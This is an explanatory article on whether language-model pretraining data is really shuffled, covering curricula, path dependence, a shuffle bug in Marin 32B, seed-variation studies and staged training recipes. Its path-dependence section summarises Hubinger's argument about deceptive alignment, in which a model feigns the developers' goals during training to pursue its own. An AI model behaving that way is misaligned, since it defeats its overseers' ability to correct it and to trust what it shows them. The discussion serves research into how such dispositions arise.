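# How shuffled language model pretraining really is: data order, curricula and annealing

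## What it means for training data to be shuffled, and why it matters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers build one in two main phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and papers. During post-training, developers fine-tune the resulting base model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant or an agent. People usually describe the pretraining text as arriving in random order. That detail matters in debates about how far language models resemble animals and people as learners, and about how a model comes to behave as it does.

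### How pretraining works

Developers count text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

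Training lowers this loss in small steps. Each step uses a batch, a set of text sequences that in a large run adds up to millions of tokens. The computer works out the average loss on the batch and its gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which scales how far each batch moves the parameters. Optimizers used in practice smooth and rescale the gradient, but the basic step is the same. Developers mostly go through the text only once, so a typical document updates the parameters at just one point in the run. The runs are long. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage for Qwen3, a family of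 Chinese models, covered 30 trillion tokens.

A stage is a stretch of training with its own learning rate schedule, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) or data mixture (the shares of tokens that come from web text, code, mathematics and other sources). Many developers now insert a stage called midtraining before post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a stage in which the model still predicts the next token, but on selected data with more specialist and instructional material.

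### What a shuffle does

Training data are shuffled when each batch is a random draw from one fixed distribution. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Step ten and step one million have the same expected mix of sources, and a document's content can't be predicted from its position in training. Shuffling doesn't reorder the text within a document, so a recipe still runs from the ingredients to the serving suggestions, but the documents before and after it are random.

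When the data is shuffled, every batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the loss over the whole mixture. If the distribution changes during the run, early and late steps reduce different losses.

Order can make a difference even when the total data are identical, because the computer calculates each gradient at wherever the parameters happen to be. Take two batches, A and B. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, training on A and then B gives a result that differs from B and then A by roughly

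η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The learning rate is small and appears squared, so one swap hardly matters. In a random shuffle the effects of many swaps tend to cancel. A curriculum, which is any deliberate ordering of the data by difficulty, quality or source, can make them add up.

Shuffling makes every document as likely to come late in training as early. One might conclude that no part of the corpus shapes the model as childhood shapes a person, and that the finished model depends on what the corpus contained, not on the order in which the model saw it. This argument from shuffled data is most interesting when it is applied to dispositions rather than knowledge. Dispositions are stable tendencies in how a model behaves, such as refusing harmful requests or favouring honest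 actions.

### The contrast with animals and children

What an animal encounters today depends on where it went yesterday. Language models aren't pretrained on experience connected in this way, which is partly why John Carmack, a game programmer who turned to reinforcement learning research, chose not to work on them. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he contrasts learning from "a stream of interactive experience" with a "throw-everything-in-a-blender" approach.

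Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, draw on cognitive science to contrast how toddlers and AI models learn. A toddler with a new toy may try it out at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and the toddler controls the switching between these. An AI model gets data that engineers collected and curated, and after deployment it learns essentially nothing. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts. They propose a design with one component for learning by observation, one for learning by action, and a controller that switches between them and selects the data.

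A related dispute is whether training a neural network is more like evolution or like learning within one lifetime. Some alignment researchers, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect a "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities suddenly generalize far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. They argue partly from human evolution, which selected for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. How much this precedent proves depends on which comparison is more accurate.

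Quintin Pope, a leading proponent of shard theory, argues that training is like a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the rapid rise in human capabilities to causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and human capabilities rose rapidly once culture could pass learning from one generation to the next. A network keeps its parameters from each training step to the next, so training has no comparable loss of learning whose end could produce a similar rise. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes Pope's picture of training as "a single, continuous lifetime".

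In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope argued that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting their input, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct the result. But reward acts on people throughout their lives, he said, while developers usually introduce it at the end of training, and he welcomed work that spreads it across all of pretraining. Shard theory gives a reason to care about this difference. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a page from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system then strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet. People's choices thus help determine which rewards they get and which values they develop, whereas a model trained on a fixed corpus has no influence over the data it learns from.

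Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, agrees with Pope that training corresponds to a lifetime but finds this much less reassuring. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, defines online learning as receiving data in sequence and learning from each new item, in use as well as in training. People learn this way even within a single problem, because what they work out in the first five minutes changes how they think in the next five. GPT-3 does not learn this way, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers.

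In the comments under Pope's post, Byrnes compared two ways for a researcher to spend a week trying to come up with a good AI experiment. Under option A, the researcher must read AI literature all week, at exactly one second per word, with a random number generator choosing the papers and their order. Under option B, the researcher can follow promising threads, sit and think, and reread whatever was confusing. Byrnes finds it obvious that B leads to far more progress, and he sees AI that can learn this way as a possible route to very fast advances. A commenter agreed that anyone would pick B and that brains learn more efficiently than networks, but disputed the conclusion about very fast advances. With existing methods, the commenter would still use most of the computation for next-token prediction, and saw no particular reason for self-directed learning to improve in jumps.

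Byrnes later added a worry about motives in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), which describes learners that generate ideas, select the sound ones and keep building on them. Such learners change their own circumstances, as humans did, and so face options that their training never covered. Their knowledge remains reliable because experience corrects false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects their values.

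Other writers reject the comparison between pretraining and a lifetime. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, compares pretraining to evolution, because both slowly compress a vast record into a compact form, and compares inference, the use of the trained model, to a lifetime. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* likewise treats "earlier in the conversation" as ChatGPT's version of earlier in life. On this view, a model can be compared with a person even though its pretraining data is in random order, because the conversation, which corresponds to a person's experience, is in order.

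### Offline is not the same as shuffled

In Byrnes's option A, the reader has a fixed reading speed, can't choose what to read, and gets the papers in an arbitrary order. A good teacher could solve the ordering problem by arranging the papers from introductory to advanced, but the reader still couldn't choose what to read.

Data are offline when someone fixes them before training and nothing the learner does can change them. Dupoux and colleagues give formulas that show what this involves. In learning from observation, the aim is to find the parameters that minimize the expected loss over examples from a distribution D, and D stays the same whatever the learner does. In learning from action, the agent's policy π gives an action a in the current state s, and the world M supplies the next state:

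aₜ ~ π(·|sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ M(·|sₜ, aₜ)

A different policy would lead to different states, and so to different data. Shuffling is a separate matter and concerns only whether the order of the data carries information.

Whether a learner influences its data is separate from whether the data arrive in a random order, as human infancy shows. Dupoux and colleagues note that between 6 and 12 months babies get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing those of others. Babies don't choose their native language, so in this respect the data are close to offline, but they come in a definite order and at a definite age. Babies' bodies also impose an order, because children are short-sighted at birth and their muscles work in groups, which Dupoux and colleagues describe as "a kind of curriculum". Conversely, some game-playing programs influence their data but train on it in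 random order, by storing their own past moves and drawing from them at random.

When a developer divides pretraining into stages, the order of the data becomes informative, but the model still has no part in choosing it. This is the case, for example, when a model gets most of its mathematics in the last tenth of the run. The data stop being offline when developers apply reinforcement learning to the model's own outputs, because what the model writes then affects what it learns from next.

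The two properties support different arguments. Byrnes's concern about learners that change their own circumstances requires data that depend on the learner, which a fixed corpus cannot provide in any order. A formative period requires only that the data be ordered. Evidence that developers change the mixture partway through training therefore does not affect Byrnes's argument, but it refutes the first premise of the argument from shuffled data.

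It does not show that the order has lasting effects. Wang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ordering of training inputs for a neural network learner* that experiments on human learners find that the order of examples matters, but they knew of no systematic study of training neural networks without random batches.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took as well as on the total data. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger set out the case for both high and low path dependence in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). The talk was about a model that behaves well in training only because it is trying to look well behaved in order to pursue some other goal. Such a model acts the same as a sincere one throughout training, so which of them emerges depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendency to find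 some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

If path dependence is high, training runs can end in very different models depending on the path each took. Hubinger's first piece of evidence is that when researchers fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same data, some pairs of copies generalized almost identically to new tasks while others differed completely. In starker cases from reinforcement learning, one run learns the task and another run of the same set-up learns almost nothing. The reinforcement learning evidence applies less well to pretraining, because an agent's early behaviour determines its later data, so small differences can compound.

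If path dependence is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. As evidence, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a small network trained on an arithmetic task goes a long time without finding the rule and then learns the exact algorithm, as if the earlier training had not mattered. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent finds a given solution with how often one would get it by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that perform well. The two probabilities were similar. Random drawing has no training history, so the match suggests that the path training takes has little effect on the solution it reaches. Grokking is weaker evidence about dispositions, since arithmetic has one correct rule and conduct may not.

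Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought both high and low were plausible and allowed for a continuum between them. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) later provided evidence for regularity. In more than 1,400 saved versions of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, predictions changed over pretraining in highly consistent ways across three architectures and two datasets. However, the study measured how models predict words, and two models could match closely on that and still differ in how they treat a harmful request.

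The same finding shows that a model can go through phases even if its data does not. Hubinger's argument for the high case depends on the order of such phases within the model. Suppose a model starts with rough stand-ins for the goal its developers intend. If training perfects those goals before the model learns that it is in training, the model has no reason to start pretending and stays sincere. Hubinger thinks the reverse order is more likely: the model comes to understand its training while its goals are still rough, and a small change that makes those goals long-term is then enough to make it pretend to share the developers' goal. If training works this way, the same documents in a different order might produce a different disposition, for instance if text about AI training came before most examples of good conduct.

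If path dependence is low, the order of the data would not matter, and a developer who wanted the model to have other dispositions would have to change the total data or the training method. The kind of model that training produces would depend mostly on which is simplest. Hubinger thinks simplicity favours deception in this case too, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a sincere one needs a specification of the right goal or a pointer to it.

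Robert Kirk, commenting under Hubinger's post, doubted both parts of this argument. He argued that a model needs a capable picture of the world before it can plan for the long term, so sincere goals might be easier to form early in training, while that picture is still crude. On simplicity, he pointed out that a deceptive model must also represent the training goal in order to fake it, and a sincere model could point to the same representation.

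## How data are shuffled, and what a different shuffle changes

Fully shuffling trillions of tokens is difficult because the text doesn't fit in a computer's working memory. Developers write a data loader, a program that selects the text for each batch and fetches it when it's needed. Some loaders produce batches that are close to independent random draws, while others partly preserve the order in which the text was stored on disk.

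### From documents to batches

The developer first converts every document into tokens. Documents differ in length, but a model trains on sequences of one fixed length, so the developer then packs the documents by joining them end to end, usually with a special token at each boundary, and cutting the result into equal pieces. One sequence can therefore hold several short web pages or a small part of a book.

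Pythia, a family of small open models from the research group EleutherAI, is a convenient example because its training data and many saved versions are public. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) explains that each Pythia sequence has 2,049 tokens, which gives 2,048 next-token predictions. A batch has 1,024 sequences, and a run has 143,000 batches, or about 300 billion tokens.

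After packing, the program builds an index that records where each sequence starts. *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises*, an engineering post by the language model developer Guide Labs, recommends an index that makes every sequence equally quick to load. If distant sequences were slower to load than neighbouring ones, a thorough shuffle would slow training.

The loader then needs a permutation, which assigns one stored sequence to each position in the training order and uses every sequence exactly once. It can store the permutation as a list or calculate each entry from a formula. A formula takes almost no memory and lets a crashed run resume at the right place without a saved list.

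Most corpora combine several sources, and many loaders shuffle each source separately, then draw from the sources according to the data mixture. Marin 32B, an open model, got 2.27% of its tokens from a collection of program code during the main part of its training. Most of its batches had 8,192 sequences, so about 186 sequences in each were code. Drawing by source keeps this share steady from batch to batch, which limits the damage if the shuffle within a source is poor.

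### What a shuffle leaves in order

A shuffle keeps the text within each document together, and it can also keep neighbouring documents together. If the developer packs documents into sequences before shuffling, two documents in the same sequence stay together in every possible ordering. They may well be related, for instance as two pages from the same website.

The software behind Pythia shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. A new shuffle therefore changes which unrelated text comes just before a document in the same sequence, as well as when the document appears in training. Because this produces sequences that no other run contains, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

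Larger traces of order can remain when the loader mixes only part of the corpus at a time. Developers store a corpus as many files, called shards. A simple loader reads the shards one after another into a buffer and draws sequences at random from it. If the buffer holds 10,000 sequences and one shard holds a million sequences from a single website, nearly every batch will come from that website for a long stretch of training, although the order within the stretch is random. Guide Labs advises a uniform shuffle of the whole dataset and warns that a sharded shuffle can make training chaotic.

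### A faulty shuffle in Marin 32B

The developers of Marin 32B found a fault of this kind late in training. In a public retrospective, Marin gives the formula that its loader used for the permutation:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

Here x is the position in the training order, N is the number of items in the dataset, and a and b are fixed whole numbers. "Mod N" means the count restarts from zero when it reaches N. If a and N share no factor greater than 1, the formula gives every item exactly once.

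With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. This order steps through the data with a constant stride, though it looks mixed. With a million items and the same stride of 3, the first 8,192 items all come from the first 24,574 places on disk. If the stored data are sorted in any way, a batch of those 8,192 items consists of related text.

The run lasted 192,000 steps, and in the last 32,000 the team lowered the learning rate and added more carefully selected data. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out validation text did not change. If the model had broken, both losses would have moved, so the team concluded that the text in the batches had changed, even though nobody had changed the mixture.

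The team reran the last part of training, from step 160,000, with a permutation based on a Feistel network, a construction best known from cryptography. Each item's position is written as a binary number, and its digits are split into two halves and scrambled over several rounds with different keys. Each round is reversible, so every item still appears exactly once, but items that are close together on disk end up far apart in training. The shift in the loss did not recur, and validation losses improved on many kinds of text.

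The average score over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but not all of this rise came from better shuffling. The team had also replaced its mathematics data, which by accident contained questions from the GSM8K test, and had added Python code at about step 174,000. The largest gains were on HumanEval, a programming test (from 29.3 to 42.7), and on GSM8K (from 54.7 to 69.1). On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 86.1 to 85.9. The shuffling fault clearly distorted the training loss, but the comparison doesn't measure how much it harmed the finished model.

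### Why order can matter at all

For some learners no shuffle could make a difference. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of the same items is equally probable. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis θ and multiplies it by the probability that θ gives to each observation:

p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ)

A product is the same in any order, so the learner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the data come in. For example, suppose the learner starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After seven heads and three tails, in any order, it gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of landing heads.

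The Bayesian learner can ignore order because it keeps a probability for every hypothesis, whereas gradient descent keeps only one setting of the parameters and changes it with every batch.

Two training steps are enough to derive the earlier formula for swapping batches A and B. Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start, and take the gradients g and the second derivatives H at that point. A step on A leads to

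θ₁ = θ₀ − η g_A

At this new point the gradient for B is no longer g_B. The parameters have moved by −η g_A, so the gradient is roughly g_B − η H_B g_A. A step on B then gives

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

The same calculation with B first gives

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

The first three terms are identical. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

*Commutator Memory* (2026) makes the same comparison and gives the approximation's error as order η³, which is negligible for small learning rates. The expression in brackets is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order.

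The expression also has some predictive power in real language models. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses the bracket to predict which order of two training domains will give the better result. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the prediction was right about 94% of the time, compared with 77.5% for a simpler method that compares only gradient directions.

Predictions of which order is better become less accurate as the stretches of training get longer. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites pretraining experiments by Sweeney in which accuracy fell from 93.0% with one step per domain to 65.3% with 50 steps, where guessing would give 50%. One explanation is that a formula for two small steps describes many steps poorly. Another, which Chen and colleagues point to, is that the better order may change when someone repeats the experiment, in which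 case no method could predict it reliably.

### Small swaps and long blocks

A model with a single parameter θ shows when these differences add up. Its loss is ½(θ − a)² on data from A and ½(θ − b)² on data from B, so training on A moves θ towards a and training on B moves it towards b. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step covers one hundredth of the remaining distance.

Both second derivatives equal 1, and g_A − g_B = b − a, so swapping two neighbouring steps changes the parameter by 0.01²(b − a), or 0.0001(b − a). If a is 0 and b is 1, the change is 0.0001.

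Now take 100 steps on A and 100 on B. The final parameter is a weighted average of its starting value, a and b. Every step multiplies what was there before by 0.99, so a step with k others after it ends up with a weight of 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ. Adding these weights gives the following totals:

| Order of the 200 steps | Weight on the start | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on A, then 100 on B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
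| 100 on B, then 100 on A | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| A and B in alternation | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Random shuffle | 0.13 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |

The ranges in the last row are one standard deviation. Two random shuffles give almost the same result, while two blocks give the later data almost three times the weight of the earlier data.

Counting swaps explains the gap. To turn the first row of the table into the second, every A step has to change places with every B step, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 swaps of neighbouring steps, all pushing the result in the same direction. Together they would move it by b − a, but later steps shrink their effects, leaving about 0.40 of that. In a random shuffle, some swaps push towards a and others towards b, so most of the effect cancels. A loader with a buffer much smaller than 100 steps would mix the two kinds of data only near the boundary between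 the blocks.

The example probably exaggerates what happens in a large network, because one parameter cannot satisfy both a and b. A network with billions of parameters can often fit both sets of data. Suppose the two losses have different curvature but share a minimum at c. For quadratic losses the difference between the two orders is then

η² (H_B H_A − H_A H_B)(θ − c)

which shrinks to nothing as θ approaches c. Order leaves a lasting mark if the data pull in different directions or if training stops before the model has fitted them.

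Chen and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a student who has two textbooks. The order of reading would not matter if the student could reread both until further reading changed nothing, the books never contradicted each other, and learning one never meant forgetting the other. Pretraining is far from meeting these conditions, since most documents appear only once and web pages often contradict each other.

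They tested the idea in 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using skills from competition mathematics. The largest effect of training one skill before another was 6.2 percentage points of accuracy. Repeating that comparison twice gave 1.0 and −1.5 points, so the original result was mostly noise. The largest of several noisy differences will look large even if no real difference exists.

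Mixing two skills, by contrast, beat training them in separate blocks by 4.8 points on average, and did better for all six pairs. About three quarters of the advantage came from less forgetting of the skill trained first. The result agrees with the one-parameter model, in which mixed and blocked data give clearly different outcomes, but fine-tuning on two skills is much smaller in scale than pretraining.

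In another experiment, more relevant to dispositions, Chen and colleagues split a corpus at random and wrote the answers in each half according to a different convention, both of them correct. Training on the halves in blocks rather than mixed together made almost no difference to accuracy, but it changed how often the model used one of the conventions by 27 percentage points in one corpus and 44 in another, compared with half a point when both halves followed the same convention. The effect disappeared when they stated in each training input which convention applied.

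Much of what people call a model's disposition is like a convention in this respect. A corpus contains polite and rude replies, and frank and evasive ones, and fitting the text well does not determine which kind the model will produce by default. If the result carries over to pretraining, long blocks could affect these defaults while barely changing scores on knowledge tests.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

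Ordinary shuffles contain no long blocks, so the theory predicts that two of them should produce similar models. Researchers can check this with runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random number generator. A new seed normally changes both the shuffle and the initialization, the parameters' random starting values.

The main resource for studying the effect of a different shuffle is the PolyPythias collection, for which van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models. With the five existing models, the collection has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs. Those runs, with seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and finished more than two standard deviations from the average. Both the shuffle and the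 initialization differed between seeds, so either could have been the cause.

Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but chose different answers to many questions. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5.

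Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size. They compared the models' next-token predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The predictions barely changed in the first 16 steps. They then became more alike until about step 256, while every model was learning how common each word is. From there until about step 2,000 they moved apart, as the models began to use context in different ways, even though all of the models were improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

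By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had before training began. A model sees few examples of a rare word, so random differences between runs have less chance to average out. Fehlauer and colleagues did not separate the effect of the shuffle from that of the initialization, and they included seed 3, one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters.

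In a study of training phases that also covered many existing models, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 new models of between 130 and 169 million parameters. They used six seeds for each of three architectures, and models with the same seed were trained on the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models differed in seed or architecture. The runs were short, at 4,000 steps.

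A correlation of 0.93 can occur alongside a kappa of 0.5 because most words in a text are easy and models predict them in roughly the same way, whereas a small difference in probability can change the answer to a close multiple-choice question. Fehlauer and colleagues add that correlation can hide real differences. Two models that predict words only from how common they are, but with different levels of confidence, would have a correlation near 1.

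Few of these measurements concern dispositions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias and found that the results varied widely between seeds. They attributed this more to unreliable tests than to real differences between the models.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined the ten models with 410 million parameters more closely. One test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other does not. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The ten models scored between 48.8 and 52.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Seeds 3 and 4, the runs with jumps in their loss, had the two lowest scores, and the other eight models were within about two points of each other.

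Scores for individual categories varied much more. For stereotypes about physical appearance, they ranged from 45.8 to 65.3. That category has only 72 pairs, so this 19-point range is a difference of 14 answers.

Yahia and colleagues also tested 25 models of one billion parameters that differed in the composition of their training data. The models' overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 across the ten seeds. Changing the data's composition therefore affected the score somewhat more than changing the seed did, though the comparison is rough because the two groups differ in size and in training. The score also measures preferences between two sentences, which are very different from the behavior of a finished assistant.

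### Separating the shuffle from the initialization

The PolyPythias collection includes six 160-million-parameter models that seemed to allow a cleaner test. According to the release, three have a new data order with the original initialization, and three have a new initialization with the original data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these models to study which kinds of text help most at different points in training. The broad pattern was the same in all six, and data order seemed to cause slightly more variation than initialization.

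Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then found a mistake in the release, which they report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The three models with a supposedly new initialization have different parameters at step 0, but at step 1 their parameters are identical to those of the original Pythia-160M, as if the software had overwritten them.

To check the data order, they looked at which rare tokens had not yet appeared in each model's training. A token's entry in the model's vocabulary table barely changes until the token appears in a batch, so the unchanged entries can be used to identify the order. The pattern of unchanged entries in these three models also matched the original.

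The main known difference was in Pythia's optimizer, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. In these three runs, the averages still included one gradient from the discarded parameters. By the end of training, the three models' parameters were about as far from the original as those of models trained with a different data order.

The comparison between data order and initialization therefore does not measure the effect of initialization, because the models meant to isolate it were near-repeats of the original run. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of what a shuffle does, because a trivial disturbance at the start can produce the same distance. A fair test has to compare a run on the new shuffle with a repeat run on the old one. Even a repeat will not be exact, since a different number of processors changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the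 rounding errors accumulate.

Tang and colleagues retrained two models with truly different initializations and the original data order. They then compared the effects of order and initialization through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. They fine-tuned a teacher model to favour a particular animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student model on those lists. They measured how much more probability the student then gave to that animal when completing a sentence about its favourite.

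When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, the student's preference rose above that of every comparison model in 97% of runs. The share fell to 47% when the two had the same initialization but different data orders, and to 16% when they had the same data order but different initializations. Among the students that exceeded every comparison model, the median rise was 35 percentage points with the same pretrained model, 6.0 with different data orders and 1.9 with different initializations.

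By this measure, a new shuffle changes a model's internal workings considerably, and a new initialization changes them more. But the result depends on how the student is taught. When the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of from lists of numbers, the preference passed between all these kinds of pairs, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The test measures how readily one model picks up a preference that researchers gave to another, so two models could differ widely on it and still behave alike. None of these studies changed only the shuffle and then tested for honesty or refusals.

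## How the data change from stage to stage in recent models

Most developers of recent large models shuffle their data only within a stage, and change the mixture from one stage to the next.

### From one mixture to several

The Pythia models, from 2023, were trained the older way, on a single data mixture throughout. Within two years, most well-documented models had at least one later stage with different data.

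*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives running token totals for several models whose developers released their data. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion tokens, then ran a 50-billion-token midtraining stage three times and averaged the results. Apertus 70B had trained on 12 trillion tokens when its final stages began and 15 trillion when they ended. Marin 32B, the model with the faulty shuffle, finished the main part of its training at 5.4 trillion of 6.5 trillion tokens. The later stages thus made up about 4% to 20% of the total, depending on the model.

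The order of the stages isn't standard either. Developers usually train on short sequences first and then extend the context length in a separate stage. Meta extended Llama 3.1's context before midtraining, the Qwen team did so after midtraining, and the developers of GLM 4.5 waited until after supervised fine-tuning. Meta used 800 billion tokens for this stage, while some developers have used fewer than 20 billion.

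### Four recent recipes

Nvidia gives an unusually complete account of its data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia trained it first on 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, then on 5 trillion chosen for quality.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage. The table compares these with the smaller of the two Olmo 3 models. "Run" means all training before post-training.

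| Model and stage | Tokens | Share of run | Data | Learning rate | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, phase 1 | 15T | 75% | Broad mixture, 49% from web crawls | Rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, then constant | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, phase 2 | 5T | 25% | 38% from web crawls, more selected PDFs | Falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, long context | 33B | 0.2% | 46% long-context data, 54% phase 2 data | Constant at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1M in 92% of steps, 4K in the rest |
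| K2-Horizon 375B, phase 1 | 7.05T | 41% | Initial mixture | Rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, then constant | 8K |
| K2-Horizon 375B, phase 2 | 8.05T | 47% | More web text, less source code, more code reasoning | Rises again to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, then constant | 8K |
| K2-Horizon 375B, midtraining 1 | 1.09T | 6% | Long documents, reasoning, instructions, agent data | Rises again to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, falls to a tenth | 32K |
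| K2-Horizon 375B, midtraining 2 | 0.50T | 3% | Same kinds of data | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 128K |
| K2-Horizon 375B, midtraining 3 and 4 | 0.32T | 2% | Same kinds of data | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 512K |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 5.93T | 98% | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs | Rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴, falls to a tenth | 8K |
| Olmo 3 7B, midtraining | 100B | 1.6% | Mostly synthetic mathematics, code, questions and reasoning, with selected web text | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, falls to zero | 8K |
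| Olmo 3 7B, long context | 50B | 0.8% | 34% long PDFs, 66% midtraining data | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, falls to zero | 64K |
| Solar Open 2, general | 10T | 84% | Broad selected mixture | – | – |
| Solar Open 2, intensive | 1T | 8% | The best part of the same data, repeated | – | – |
| Solar Open 2, length expansion | 0.87T | 7% | Stricter selection, long documents, reasoning and agent data | – | Up to 1M |

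Nemotron's developers spread the change in data over a quarter of the run, while Olmo 3's developers concentrated it in the last 2.5%. Nemotron's learning rate fell continuously through phase 2, but Olmo 3 7B started midtraining with a learning rate about seven times the one it had at the end of pretraining.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice, with the last 100 billion tokens in a different random order each time. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of mathematics tests, a difference of 1.4 points. Averaging their parameters produced a model that scored 69.7, 2.9 points above the better of the two.

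All four developers publish their models' weights, but even developers who do this rarely describe their data in full. These recipes don't show how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google order the text for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Those companies probably use some staging too, because the practical reasons for it apply to any large run. But a claim that their models learned from shuffled text, or from a particular sequence of stages, needs separate evidence.

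### K2-Horizon from start to finish

The K2 team trained its 375-billion-parameter model on batches of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, or about 34 million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 4,500 steps and stayed there. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the data mixture.

The change was partly a correction. The run had started before all the data pipelines were ready, and by the time they were, the team had settled on a somewhat different mixture for its other models. It chose the phase 2 mixture so that the two phases combined would match that target. This plan depends on the assumption that order is unimportant, since a surplus of web text in phase 2 has to make up for a shortage in phase 1. The argument from shuffled data depends on the same assumption. Testing that assumption would have required a second 375-billion-parameter run on a constant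 mixture.

At the boundary between phases 1 and 2, the team kept the parameters but discarded the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. It then raised the learning rate from near zero to the old peak over 1,000 steps. The training loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1, 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, and 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps of phase 2. The new mixture may be harder to predict, so the higher loss doesn't show that the model got worse.

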